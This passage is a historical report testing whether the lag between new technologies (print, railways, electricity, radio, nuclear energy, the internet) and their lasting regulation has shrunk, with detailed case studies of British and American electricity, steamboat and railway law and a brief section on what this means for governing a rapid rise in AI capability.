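# Whether the lag between technical change and institutional settlement has been shrinking

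## The question and the six technologies

By a familiar count, the wait between a new technology and the lasting rules that govern it has fallen from about 260 years for print to 57 for railways, 53 for electricity, 31 for radio, 19 for nuclear energy and 5 for the internet. If this trend is real, societies have become far quicker at bringing new technology under law, but each number depends on which start and end dates are chosen. The count for print could start with the first press or with the spread of presses across Europe, and it could stop at the first licensing order or at the first copyright act. These choices can change a number by decades, and a trend that appears under one set of choices may disappear under another.

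In this report, a technical breakthrough is the event from which the lag is counted: an invention, a first public use or the start of mass use. These can be far apart, so a lag is hard to interpret without knowing which one it starts from. An institutional settlement is the set of rules and bodies by which a society governs a technology, once the main parties accept who decides and under what law, even if they still dispute prices and penalties. The settlement lag is the number of years from a stated breakthrough to a stated settlement. A first response is the first general rule made for a technology, whether or not it lasted or worked. A durable settlement is one whose core rule or governing body is still in force 25 years after adoption.

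Traffic rules for cars in Britain show how much the measured lag depends on these distinctions. Karl Benz patented his motor car in Germany in 1886. In 1896 Parliament freed light motor vehicles from the limits of four miles an hour and less that it had written for steam traction engines, and capped them at 14 miles an hour instead. That was the first response, and the cap lasted seven years. The Motor Car Act of 1903 then required owners to register their cars and drivers to hold a licence. Both requirements were still law 25 years later, which makes them a durable settlement. Counted from the patent, the lag is 10 years to the first response and 17 to the durable settlement. However, cars became common in Britain only in the 1920s, and if that is counted as the breakthrough, the lag is negative because the settlement came first.

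Starting from mass use is reasonable because much of the need for rules arises only then. Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, quotes the American sociologist William Ogburn's remark that one person driving through a city has no particular social effect, and that it takes tens of thousands of cars meeting at a crossroads to produce one.

### Ogburn's cultural lag

The idea that such a delay can be measured in years owes most to Ogburn (1886–1959), who proposed the hypothesis of cultural lag in 1922. He was a pioneer of statistics in sociology. According to Otis Dudley Duncan in the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, many sociologists felt that Ogburn's main influence came from his insistence on verification. But Duncan quotes a letter in which Ogburn wrote that his interest in social change had been largely in significance and meaning rather than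 in method.

Ogburn divided culture into material culture (houses, factories, machines, raw materials and products) and non-material culture (customs, beliefs, laws and governments). He called the part of non-material culture that people use to deal with material things, such as the law on factory accidents, adaptive culture. Because the parts of culture depend on one another, a change in one calls for changes in others. He thought that in modern times the first change usually comes in material culture. Inventions are mostly combinations of earlier inventions, so they multiply as the stock of them grows, which he compared to compound interest. The adaptive culture changes later. Until it does, people live under rules made for conditions that no longer exist, a state he called maladjustment. The lag is the length of that period.

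To establish a lag in a particular case, Ogburn needed two dates, and he also had to show that the old rule had suited the old conditions, that it suited the new ones less well, and that the new rule suited them better. The case he tested in full was the law on industrial accidents in the United States. Brinkman and Brinkman recount in *Cultural Lag* that he took it up after the First World War because he wanted proof of the theory.

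Before machine industry, accidents at work were few, and an injured worker could sue under the common law of negligence, in which a court looked for the person at fault. Ogburn thought this arrangement tolerable for farms and workshops. As industry grew, employers acquired strong defences. They could plead that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had also been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's mistake. Ogburn cited a New York Labor Department study of 902 accidents in which 44 per cent of the injured received nothing, not even their medical expenses. Workmen's compensation replaced the search for fault with a payment that depended on the injury. Five states had such laws in force at the start of 1912, and 42 of the 48 had them by 1921. Ogburn dated the change in the law to about 1915.

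The start of the lag was harder to date because nobody had counted the early accidents, so he estimated them from the growth of industry. About 3.5 million men held industrial jobs in 1870, and if they were killed at work at the rate of the 1910s, roughly one per thousand a year, there were 3,500 deaths. Using the usual ratios between fatal and lesser injuries, he estimated another 100,000 or so accidents that disabled someone for at least four weeks. He concluded that the country had needed compensation laws from some point between 1850 and 1870 and put the lag at about half a century, though his dates allow anything from 45 to 65 years.

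They also allow a much shorter estimate of the lag. Alabama modified the employers' defences by statute in 1885, following a British act of 1880, and a few other states copied it. If that counts as the first response, the lag was 15 to 35 years. Ogburn did not treat the reformed liability laws as the end of the lag because they still left many of the injured with little or nothing.

He gave several reasons for the delay. Most state legislatures met only every second year. More important, workers suffered the accidents, but a legislature representing everyone had to pass the remedy, and such reforms often put the cost on people who expected no benefit from them. He did not blame ignorance, because Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884.

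In 1933 Ogburn and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan also estimated a different interval, easily confused with the first: the time inventions take to become ready for commerce. According to Godin, their estimates ranged from two years to several hundred, with a median of 33. A settlement lag counted from the invention includes this interval, when there may be little to govern. If inventions now reach the market sooner, that lag would shrink even if legislatures were no faster.

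### What the critics objected to

Sociologists attacked the hypothesis from the 1930s onward. The best-known critic is C. Wright Mills (2000), who argued in *The Sociological Imagination*, first published in 1959, that anyone who says an institution lags is saying that it ought to have changed. He wrote, "Judgments are thus disguised as statements about a time sequence."

Ogburn's second worked case, American forestry policy, supports this. He held that the policy had lagged by at least a quarter of a century. He based the end date on events, namely the conservation congresses and land withdrawals of Theodore Roosevelt's time. The start date, around 1875, was when he thought an extensive conservation movement should have begun, though nothing in particular happened to the forests that year. The accident case has a milder form of the same weakness, because 1870, the year on which he based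 his estimate of deaths and injuries, is also the first for which the census gave him comparable figures on occupations.

A second criticism is aimed at the assumption that the parts of a culture ought to fit together. Osborne argues in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist* that the hypothesis presumes that cultures are integrated wholes and that change is progress, and concludes that nobody can measure it, falsify it or replicate its results. Briggle and Mitcham argue more narrowly, in the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*, that parts of a culture may change at different speeds and stop fitting smoothly without one of them being "behind", and that a society might slow the faster part instead of speeding up the slower one. Even Ogburn had noted that some hunting peoples are monogamous and others polygamous, and he accepted that societies can live with very varied combinations of tools and institutions.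 If so, a new machine does not dictate which law should follow it, and it is harder to say when the right law is in place.

Mills also complained that people who speak of lag seldom ask which interest groups and decision-makers are behind the different rates of change. He added that they forget technology can itself lag when it is held back from developing as fast as it could, and gave household technology and personal transport as examples. Brinkman and Brinkman quote him elsewhere as saying that this happened because entrenched interests controlled the patents.

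Not all of this criticism applies to Ogburn. He did discuss classes that profit from existing conditions and resist change. He also allowed that the leading change could be economic or ideological as well as technological, although this exposes him to the objection, from a critic quoted in an earlier article by Brinkman and Brinkman, that a theory with lags becomes "so labile and so indistinct" that it can fit almost any pattern. He admitted that adaptation is a matter of degree, that the start and end of a lag are often unclear, and that not every proposed reform is proof of a lag, but he answered that unclear boundaries do not make a lag unreal. In the accident case he also had evidence that did not depend on his own preferences: the share of victims who went unpaid, the years that claims spent in court, and the speed with which the states abandoned the old system once a few had done so.

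The stronger reply is to give up the part of the hypothesis that the critics attacked. The settlement lag is the time from one event, such as a patent or a first public service, to another, such as a statute that the main parties came to accept. Measuring it does not require saying that the statute should have come sooner or that it suited the technology. It is a more modest measure than Ogburn's, and a long lag does not prove harm. Choosing the events still takes judgement, but the choices are visible, so another person can choose differently and see whether the answer changes. Ogburn's readers could not check his judgements as easily. A row of six falling numbers still has much the same appeal as Ogburn's idea. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of why that idea stayed plausible for so long, attributes its appeal to an image of objective measurement that let social scientists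 take sides while appearing impartial.

### The six technologies

Print, as meant here, began in Mainz around 1450, when Johannes Gutenberg combined movable metal type with a press. Printers could then produce hundreds of copies of a text in the time a scribe needed for a few. Rulers and churches wanted to control what was printed, and printers and authors wanted to know who owned the texts.

Steam railways began carrying goods and passengers on a commercial scale in the 1820s and 1830s. A single company often had the only fast route to a town, so its charges became a public issue, as did its accidents. Electricity posed a similar problem of local monopoly. Scientists had known how to generate current since the 1830s, but central power stations began selling it to the public for lighting only in about 1880, and most homes got it much later.

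Guglielmo Marconi and others developed radio in the 1890s. It first carried telegraph signals to ships, and broadcasting to the public began around 1920. Two nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so someone has to allocate the frequencies.

Nuclear energy comes from splitting heavy atomic nuclei, a process chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938. It powered bombs within seven years and public electricity grids within about sixteen. Because the same materials can serve both uses, governments had to deal with one another as well as with their own industries. The arrival of nuclear energy briefly revived interest in cultural lag, and Briggle and Mitcham still use nuclear weapons as an example of knowledge that advanced faster than the political institutions needed to control it.

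The internet grew out of a network that linked a few American research computers in 1969. The public began using it in the 1990s through the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages. No single company or state runs the internet, and users produce much of what it carries, so legislators had to decide who is legally responsible for what users post.

### Why the length of the lag matters for AI

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI. Each better system would speed up work on its successor, so progress that would otherwise take decades might take a few years or less.

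If the fall from 260 years to 5 in the familiar series is real and still under way, a settlement for AI might take only a year or two, and societies could hope to reach it while the explosion was still going on. If the fall comes from the choice of dates, the series gives no grounds for that hope. A settlement that took ten or twenty years would arrive after the explosion had ended, so rules for the explosion would have to exist in advance. Ogburn thought a society could conceivably work out its adaptation before the material change arrived, but only with a very high degree of planning, prediction and control.

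## When the interval begins: the case of electricity

The familiar figure of 53 years for electricity matches the time from 1882, when Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York, to 1935, when the US Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act and the Federal Power Act. Both dates are reasonable, but a historian could just as reasonably start from another event and report no lag, or a lag of more than a century.

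### Four possible starts

Grübler (1996), in *Time for a Change*, distinguishes invention (the first demonstration that a thing can work), innovation (in his main example, the first commercial use) and diffusion (the later spread). Scientific discovery usually comes before all three, so the lag can be counted from any of four events.

Starting the interval at the discovery assumes that people who knew the principle could foresee what the law would have to deal with. Michael Faraday found in 1831 that moving a magnet through a coil of wire produces a current, and most generators still work this way. But nobody in 1831 sold electric power or strung cables over a street, so there was nothing to govern.

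Starting the interval at a working invention assumes that legislators can foresee its uses and dangers once they can see the machine. Electricity has no single date of invention. Kennedy and Delargy (2025) note in *The False Start*, a study of early British electrical companies, that Humphry Davy publicly demonstrated electric light in 1808, before Faraday's discovery. In 1866 engineers found that electromagnets could generate much stronger currents than permanent magnets or batteries, and in the late 1870s Edison and Joseph Swan showed lamps gentle enough for a living room. The table below uses 1866 because large-scale supply depended on the better generator. Long gaps at this stage are normal. According to Grübler, major innovations of the past two centuries typically took 15 to 40 years to get from invention to innovation.

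Counting from the first public or commercial use assumes that the need for rules arises when companies start digging up streets and customers start depending on a supplier. Historians disagree on this date too. *Shorting the Future?* (2020), also by Kennedy and Delargy, dates the industry from large public demonstrations of lighting in Paris in May 1877. A central station lit streets in San Francisco in 1879, and William Siemens built one in the Surrey village of Godalming in 1881. Edison's stations at Holborn Viaduct in London and Pearl Street in New York followed in March and September 1882, the year conventionally used as the starting date.

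Counting from mass use assumes that the law mainly has to deal with effects that appear in large numbers, which is how Ogburn thought of cars at a crossroads. Mass use has no clear starting date, so the date depends on the threshold chosen. About half of American homes had electricity by 1925 and about half of British homes by 1935. A different threshold can move the date by decades. Grübler estimates that American railways took 55 years to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of their greatest length.

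The table gives the number of years from each start to five laws. A minus sign means that the law came first.

| Start | Britain, first general act (1882) | US, Wisconsin and New York utility laws (1907) | Britain, national grid (1926) | US, federal statutes (1935) | Britain, nationalisation (1947) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery (1831) | 51 | 76 | 95 | 104 | 116 |
| Practical generator (1866) | 16 | 41 | 60 | 69 | 81 |
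| First public power stations (1882) | 0 | 25 | 44 | 53 | 65 |
| Half of homes connected (US about 1925, Britain about 1935) | −53 | −18 | −9 | 10 | 12 |

The choice of end point matters as much as the choice of start, and the American laws show that the two are connected. Until 1907 American cities mostly regulated electricity through franchises, which gave companies permission to use the streets, and cities often granted them to several competitors. According to Ranney's *Taming the jungle of public utilities*, Wisconsin's utilities raised prices and cut service after the depression of 1893 and became very unpopular. Their executives eventually decided that a state regulator would be safer for them than angry city councils. The state's law of 1907 let its railroad commission hold rates to a reasonable level. Almost all the companies accepted this, and those that did usually got a local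 monopoly in return. Wisconsin's commission, which dated from 1905, and the two that New York created in 1907 became models for many other states, according to the survey *Commission Regulation of Public Utilities*.

They were not the first state bodies with power over electricity. According to the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Department of Public Utilities history*, a state board for gas companies gained authority over electric companies on 8 June 1887. It could investigate a company's prices if a mayor, a town's selectmen or twenty customers complained, and could order a cut. Troesken's *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation* calls these powers limited and says that no other state regulated utilities, apart from railways, in the nineteenth century. Still, the board lasted until 1919, when a successor took over its work. It therefore counts as a durable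 settlement with a lag of five years from 1882, and 1907 is better understood as the year a model began to spread.

The federal statutes of 1935 dealt with a problem that hardly existed in 1882, when a station served a few streets. By the 1920s companies were sending power across state lines, and in 1927 the Supreme Court held that a state could not set the wholesale price of electricity sold into another state. The Federal Power Act gave the power to set those prices to a federal commission, and the Public Utility Holding Company Act dealt with the corporate groups that owned utilities in many states. The lag is eight years if counted from the court's ruling. Much of the 53-year lag counted from 1882 covers decades when there was little interstate trade in power to regulate.

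### The Electric Lighting Act of 1882

Britain's first general law on electricity received royal assent on 18 August 1882, five months after the Holborn Viaduct station opened and 17 days before Pearl Street did. Three years earlier, a House of Commons committee had thought a general law premature. Parliament let seven towns experiment, most with no more than £5,000 each. But at the start of the 1882 session it faced many private bills from electric companies, gas companies and town councils seeking powers to supply electricity.

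Ministers wanted to avoid a repeat of gas and water, where private companies had become monopolies before Parliament took much notice. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, Lord Sudeley also said when presenting the bill to the House of Lords that the Board of Trade should not end up as it had with railways, able to criticise but not to correct. The Act made the Board, the government department for commerce, the licensing authority.

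A council or a company could apply to the Board for a licence of up to seven years, though a company needed the council's consent. Either could also apply for a provisional order, which could run for longer and did not need the council's consent, but Parliament had to confirm it. Councils could borrow money and raise local taxes for the purpose, break up streets, and hire companies to build the works.

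The most disputed part was section 27. After 21 years, and every seven years after that, a council could force a company in its area to sell. The council would pay the market value of the land, buildings and plant in their existing condition, with nothing added for goodwill, past or future profits, or the compulsory sale. It did not have to buy a company that had failed. Lord Crawford said the clause came close to confiscation, and Lord Kimberley answered for the government that "they could not confiscate that which did not exist". Lord Salisbury then objected that the companies would carry all the risks while the profits went to the public.

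The original bill had allowed companies only seven years. The Commons raised this to 15 and the Lords to 21. Joseph Chamberlain, the minister responsible, had supported 15 years as a compromise. But in August, according to Hansard, he told the Commons that electric lighting had made very great progress in the few months since. He now expected some installations to cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, and companies would not spend that much for a 15-year term.

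*The State and Electrical Distribution*, written by Gordon in about 1891, argued that 21 years was also too short. Gordon worked in the electricity business and was writing for a book against socialism, so he was not neutral. On his reasoning, a company that spent £100,000 and expected its plant to fetch £30,000 would have to recover the other £70,000 from its customers before the sale, on top of any dividends. Leaving interest aside, that is about £3,300 a year over 21 years, or half that over 42. The extra charge would make it harder to compete with gas, and in the last years before the sale the company would have little reason to buy better machinery.

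Defenders of the clause pointed to the Tramways Act of 1870, which had similar terms. Gordon answered that the earlier law did not let councils themselves run the trams for profit, so the old company could hope to lease its line back.

By February 1888 the Board had granted 74 orders and seven licences, but according to Hansard, its president told the Commons that he knew of none being used. Parliament amended the law that year so that a council could buy a company only after 42 years, and then only at ten-year intervals.

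Accounts of the other changes conflict. Kennedy and Delargy write that the amendment reduced obstruction by councils and made them pay for a company as a going concern. Gordon, who went through the clauses, found the price terms almost unchanged, except that a valuer now had to consider that the plant was ready for immediate work. He also noted that a provisional order now required the council's consent unless the Board dispensed with it, and that the Board had granted no order without consent in the latest session he knew of. Gordon seems to be right, judging by the wording of the Act. Many of the councils that could withhold consent owned gasworks.

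### Whether the Act held back investment

The timing suggests that the Act discouraged investment. Kennedy and Delargy report that electrical companies raised about £2.2 million on British stock exchanges in 1882, £171,000 in 1883 and only £91,000 in 1886. They raised £635,000 in 1887, when investors expected the amendment, and £745,000 in 1888. Many of the companies that sold shares after the amendment had been waiting for it. Critics at the time also pointed to the central stations in large American and continental towns, where companies faced no such purchase clause.

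But Anglo-American Brush, the industry's leading company, also began to ruin itself in August 1882. It and the firms that had bought rights to its lighting system accounted for about half of the money raised that year. Its directors paid out the company's cash as a special dividend and as bonuses to themselves, and in December they asked shareholders for more money to repay loans that they had not disclosed. The shares collapsed. Equipment makers then struggled to raise money too, although section 27 applied only to suppliers. The timing of the recovery does not identify its cause either, since by 1888 the British economy had also grown past its 1882 level.

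Some historians doubt that the term frightened many people. Leslie Hannah argues that 21 years was an eternity to most investors, and *Shorting the Future?* notes that Germany later considered the same term adequate. It also finds that regulation had an "imperceptible impact" on the industry's stock market launch in 1882, but most of the boom came before the Act, so this is little evidence of its effect in the years that followed. Others, notably Ian Byatt, give more weight to competition from cheap gas.

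Kennedy and Delargy's most striking evidence is that fourteen companies bought by councils had earned their shareholders an average of 11.1 per cent a year, leaving out three that were already in liquidation. They conclude that the fears of compulsory purchase were badly misguided, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the fourteen started after the amendment, and several of the early ones had worked outside the Act. Liverpool's company, for example, which earned 9.3 per cent, ran its cables over the roofs to avoid needing the council's permission to open the streets. Only one of the companies had to sell under compulsion before 1914, so the figures show that councils usually paid well in sales by agreement, and an investor in 1883 could not have known that they would.

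The Act probably deterred some investment, but it was not the only cause of the slump and may not have been the main one. Its more lasting harm came from giving local councils control of electricity supply. Nobody in 1882 knew how large an efficient supply area would be. Alternating current later made it cheap to send power over long distances, but councils supplied only their own towns. In 1889 an official committee restricted the engineer Sebastian de Ferranti's plan to supply a wide area of London from one system. American and German towns could try different arrangements and copy the ones that worked, while Britain had a single national law.

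Parliament addressed the problem of scale with the Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926, which set up the Central Electricity Board to build a national grid and buy power first from the most efficient stations. *The 'Old AI'* (Clarke and Cooke, 2022) reports that Britain caught up with the best American practice within nine years, though Clarke and Cooke are not historians and warn that their account may contain an important error. The Electricity Act of 1947 then transferred more than 500 council and company undertakings to public boards. A lag of zero before the first law is not evidence of good governance, since Britain passed a general law in the year Edison opened his London station but took another 44 years, until the 1926 Act, to create a structure that suited the technology.

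### Dating a technology by its use

The historian David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that dates of invention are a poor guide to the history of technology. Historians tend to place a technology in the years when it was new and rare, although its greatest use often came much later. Steam power mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, and the German army of the Second World War relied heavily on horses. Since most inventions fail, historians who start from inventions also have to use hindsight to pick out the successful ones. Edgerton would rather ask what people used, where and when, and what they could have used instead.

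The starting date for electricity depends on whether we count from first use or from widespread dependence. In the early 1880s it was, in William Siemens's phrase, a "light of luxury" for hotels, theatres and rich households. By 1926 it mattered much more, because factories and ordinary homes depended on it. The year of first use also differs greatly between places, so a date from London or New York is a poor starting point for a country whose villages got power a century later.

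The objection to starting the interval at mass use is that it leaves out the years when rules were easiest to make. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a young technology is easy to change but its effects are unknown, and that once the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. Kimberley's remark about confiscation was an early version of the first half of this argument. In 1882 there were almost no electricity companies to compensate, whereas taking over the gas companies would have meant buying out established businesses.

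The British law proved hard to change. Sudeley had promised that Parliament would alter the terms if they failed to encourage supply, and Salisbury had warned that new legislation would not be easy to get. Chamberlain began work on an amendment in 1884, after a delegation of companies complained. Three bills came before the Lords in 1886, but a general election and Ireland took up most of Parliament's time that year, and the amendment passed only in 1888. By then towns such as Liverpool and Brighton had grown used to electricity supplied without legal powers.

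If the interval begins at mass use, the Act of 1926 came nine years before the start, and the count leaves out the four decades that Britain spent under unsuitable rules. First public use is a better starting point for comparing technologies because it includes those decades, others can check the date, and there was already something to govern by then. The date of mass use is still worth giving as well, because 25 years of electric lamps in a few wealthy districts affected far fewer people than the same period with power in every home.

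## When the interval ends: steamboats and railways

Robert Fulton began carrying paying passengers up the Hudson River by steamboat in 1807. The US Congress passed major safety laws for steamboats in 1838, 1852 and 1871, so the settlement lag is 31, 45 or 64 years, depending on which law counts as its end.

The interval could end with the first response, which at national level was the Act of 1838. A stricter endpoint is the first statute with working enforcement, meaning that somebody has the job of checking compliance and the power to stop or punish offenders, and uses it. A third is a durable settlement, which has to last 25 years, so historians can recognise it only in hindsight.

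### Three steamboat laws

Steamboats were dangerous mainly because their boilers exploded. The first major explosion came in 1816, and reports put the deaths between 1825 and 1830 at 273. By 1836 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, had used federal money to investigate the causes and had drafted a bill with technical standards for boilers. When further explosions led Congress to act two years later, it left out nearly all of these standards, according to *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008).

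The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required steamboat owners to have hulls inspected once a year and boilers every six months. A federal judge chose the inspectors when an owner applied, and the owner paid each inspector five dollars. The inspectors had to state whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the Act did not define fitness. Otherwise Congress relied mostly on punishment after accidents. Crew members whose negligence cost a life faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, and if a boiler burst, a court had to presume negligence until the owner showed otherwise.

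Ten years later the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, collected complaints about the Act. The judges who appointed inspectors often lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants. A captain could search several districts for the most lenient inspector, and inspectors competed for the fee. Prosecutors had brought only 18 cases in the decade. Nine ended in conviction, and in six of those the defendant later escaped all or part of the penalty. Juries would not convict an engineer of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. One of the Act's few precise instructions, to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, seemed capable of causing an explosion.

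In 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced the inspection system for passenger steamers. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, who oversaw local inspectors on fixed pay. Fees now went to the Treasury, so an inspector no longer earned more by being lenient. Inspectors had to test high-pressure boilers with water at one and a half times the permitted working pressure. They also licensed pilots and engineers, and could revoke a licence without persuading a jury. The supervising inspectors met at least once a year to make rules, which let them fill gaps in the statute without waiting for Congress.

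The new system seems to have worked. The board of supervising inspectors reported 315 deaths on the western rivers in the five years after the Act, compared with 1,571 in the five years before. But the earlier figure came from newspapers, and Mashaw notes that in the late 1850s newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If newspapers exaggerated as much before 1852, deaths fell from about 800 to 315, which is still a large drop for a period of growing traffic. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) used new data on explosions and traffic and found that the law of 1852 sharply reduced explosions at first, while the law of 1838 had not. It also found that boilers had been getting steadily safer from the beginning, and suggests that federal research may have helped more than regulation did. So 1852 is a reasonable date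 for working enforcement, even if the inspectors deserve only part of the credit.

But enforcement was uneven. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that the inspectors in its own district were not strict enough with owners. An engineer wrote in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that some of the best supervising inspectors had lost their posts because of a change of president, and that two of the replacements reportedly could not stop a steamer's engines "to save their lives". The Act also left out freight boats, ferries and tugs, and nobody was in charge of the service as a whole. In 1865 the *Sultana*, a passenger steamer with a badly repaired boiler and several times its permitted number of people aboard, exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than a thousand of them.

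Congress's 1871 law, *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*, extended inspection to nearly all American steam vessels, including freight boats, ferries and tugs. Captains and chief mates now needed licences too. A supervising inspector-general took charge of the service and had to make its administration uniform. The law lasted, and in 1905 Congress was still amending the inspection provisions instead of replacing them (U.S. Congress, 1905).

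The durable settlement can reasonably be dated to either 1852 or 1871. Congress repealed the Act of 1852 after 19 years, so if the statute itself has to survive, the settlement came in 1871 and the lag is 64 years. But the 1871 Act kept the board of supervising inspectors and the licensing of pilots and engineers, both dating from 1852. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, treats the earlier law as the basis of the Steamboat Inspection Service. A durable settlement needs only its core rule or its governing body to survive, so 45 years is the better answer. The 64-year figure measures how long it took to cover nearly all the boats.

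What counts as the first response is also open to dispute. Alabama passed a steamboat safety law in 1826, 19 years after Fulton's first service, and Louisiana and Kentucky followed before Congress acted. These laws had little effect because some contained little of substance and most steamboats travelled between states, where federal courts would not apply a single state's rules.

### Railways in Britain

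The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in September 1830 and was the first to connect two large cities with steam-hauled passenger trains. Parliament authorised each early line by a private Act, which normally set maximum charges for that line alone. According to The Peel Web's *Railway accidents*, there was virtually no general law.

That changed in August 1840, when the UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* required companies to notify the Board of Trade before opening a line and to send it tables of their charges on request. The Board could appoint inspectors and disallow company by-laws, but it could not lower charges or keep an unsafe line closed. The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act, 1842* let the Board postpone an opening and required a month's notice before a line could carry passengers.

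The first response therefore took 10 years, and enforcement for new lines followed two years later. The 1840 Act was also durable, although the regulator changed form several times. Parris, in *Government and the Railways in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, traces a Railway Department until 1844, then a short-lived Railway Board, separate Commissioners from 1846 to 1851, and then a Railway Department again. Government inspection of railways continued throughout. In 1871 Parliament rewrote the inspectors' powers, allowing them to examine lines and inquire into accidents but not to interfere in a company's affairs. That provision was still in force in May 1997 (UK Parliament, 1997).

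The Act of 1844 dealt with fares and profits. It came out of a select committee under William Gladstone, whose resolutions, reprinted by The Victorian Web, would have attached conditions to new lines if their profits reached a set percentage of capital. The Act required companies to run at least one cheap train a day on each new passenger line, stopping at every station, with covered carriages and a fare of no more than a penny a mile. This rule lasted until 1883. The Act also let the Treasury revise the charges of a new line that had been open for 21 years and was earning 10 per cent or more, and let the state buy such lines after the same period. No government used either power, but Parliament later gave town councils a similar right to buy out electric companies after 21 years.

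Track width was easier to settle. Most lines had rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, but the Great Western used about 7 feet, so passengers and goods had to change trains where the systems met. The Gauge Act of 1846 made the narrower width standard for new passenger lines in Great Britain and 5 feet 3 inches standard in Ireland. It exempted the Great Western, which ran its last broad-gauge trains in 1892. Counting from 1830, the lag was 16 years to the rule and 62 to a uniform main-line network.

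Freight charges took much longer to settle. From 1854 the law forbade companies to give one customer an unfair advantage over another, but a trader with a complaint had to take a much richer company to an ordinary court. In 1873 Parliament created the Railway Commission, a specialist tribunal of three members, for such cases. It could stop unfair preference, but it could not generally reduce a charge within the maximum set by the company's private Act. Parliament set it up for five years, kept renewing it, and in 1888 replaced it with the Railway and Canal Commission, which lasted until 1949. Other parts of the 1873 Act remained in force. For example, UK Parliament's *Light Railways (Ireland) Act, 1889* applied the Act to a new class of Irish railway.

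Parliament then fixed new maximum charges for the whole country. When these took effect at the start of 1893, companies raised many of their rates to the limit, and traders protested. An Act of 1894, passed 64 years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, required a company to prove that an increase was reasonable if a customer challenged it.

Safety rules for running trains also came late. For decades inspectors recommended equipment that companies were free to refuse. UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, passed within three months of a fatal collision near Armagh, let the Board of Trade order companies to adopt the block system, which keeps a second train out of a stretch of track until the first has left it. The Board could also order interlocking, which prevents a signalman from setting points and signals that conflict, and brakes that worked along the whole train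 and came on automatically if it broke apart. These powers were still law in January 2018, when, according to UK Parliament, an exemption for an extension of the Blackpool tramway took effect.

### Railways in the United States

Regular steam passenger service began in South Carolina in December 1830, so the American interval starts in the same year as the British one. Rhode Island set up a railway commission in 1839, and several other New England states did the same over the next two decades. Most of these commissions could investigate and advise but had little power over rates.

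Stronger laws came from the Midwest, where many farmers depended on a single line to reach a market. Between 1871 and 1874 Illinois, Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, named after a farmers' organisation, the Grange. These laws set maximum charges or gave a commission the power to set them. Wisconsin repealed its rate law after two years, once the companies had cut back service and investment. The Illinois commission lasted from 1871 until 1913, so it counts as a durable settlement, reached after a lag of 41 years in that state.

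The companies argued that the Constitution did not let a state set their prices. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about grain warehouses in Chicago, the Supreme Court held that a legislature could regulate the prices of a private business "affected with a public interest". The same day, it applied this reasoning to railways. But in 1886 it ruled that a state could not regulate rates for journeys that crossed its borders, and these journeys made up much of the traffic. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act a few months later, in February 1887.

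The Act had roots in steamboat regulation. Mashaw points out that the Senate committee whose 1874 report began the process cited the laws of 1838 and 1852 as evidence that Congress could regulate transport between states. The steamboat inspectors he describes licensed, made rules and heard appeals, which shows that Congress had built a regulatory agency 35 years before the Act. Historians often date the start of American business regulation later, to the railways, and Novak (2022), in *Willard Hurst, Technological Change, and the Transformation of American Public Law*, quotes the business historian Alfred Chandler to that effect. Congress already had the steamboat agency as a model, so the lack of one does not explain why it did not regulate the railways until 1887.

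The 1887 Act required rates to be public and "reasonable and just", and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to hear complaints. The Act is the most likely source of the familiar figure of 57 years for railways. The settlement was durable, since the commission lasted for more than a century, but for its first two decades the commission was weak. Companies could ignore its orders until a court enforced them, and in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that it could declare an old rate unreasonable but could not set a new one. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set maximum rates after a complaint, and made its orders take effect unless a court suspended them. Working enforcement over rates therefore took 76 years, 19 years longer than the creation of the commission.

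Lorries had taken much of the freight by 1980, when Congress freed most railway rates from control. It abolished the commission at the end of 1995 and gave the remaining work to a smaller board. A durable settlement can thus end, and a different kind of order may replace it.

### Comparing the two countries

The table gives the number of years from 1830 to each step.

| Step | Britain | United States |
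|---|---|---|
| First national law regulating the industry | 10 (1840) | 57 (1887) |
| Common gauge | 16 (1846, by statute) | 56 (1886, by agreement between companies) |
| National commission to hear complaints about rates | 43 (1873) | 57 (1887) |
| Legal power to require better brakes | 59 (1889) | 63 (1893) |
| Effective national control of rates | 64 (1894) | 76 (1906) |

The first row compares a British law on inspection with an American one on rates, so Britain's lead of nearly half a century is not like for like. The lags are much closer when the subject is the same. A rates commission took 43 years in Britain and 57 in the United States, and brake laws took 59 and 63. If state action counts, the United States responded slightly sooner than Britain, because Rhode Island's commission came nine years after the start and Britain's first general law came after ten.

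Gauge is the exception, because companies settled it without a statute. American companies gained from exchanging wagons, so in 1886 those in the South spent two days moving their rails to fit the rest of the network. Lower rates saved customers money at the companies' expense, so companies had good reason to contest every rate law in court. Better brakes also cost companies money, and much of the benefit went to passengers and workers.

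The philosopher John Dewey, whom Novak quotes, wrote in 1927 that law had adapted to industry "only piecemeal and haltingly, with great lag". "Piecemeal" describes the law's adaptation to railways particularly well. A single lag figure for a whole technology hides differences of 50 years between its parts, so a fair comparison between technologies has to name both the problem and the law that settled it.

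### The 25-year test

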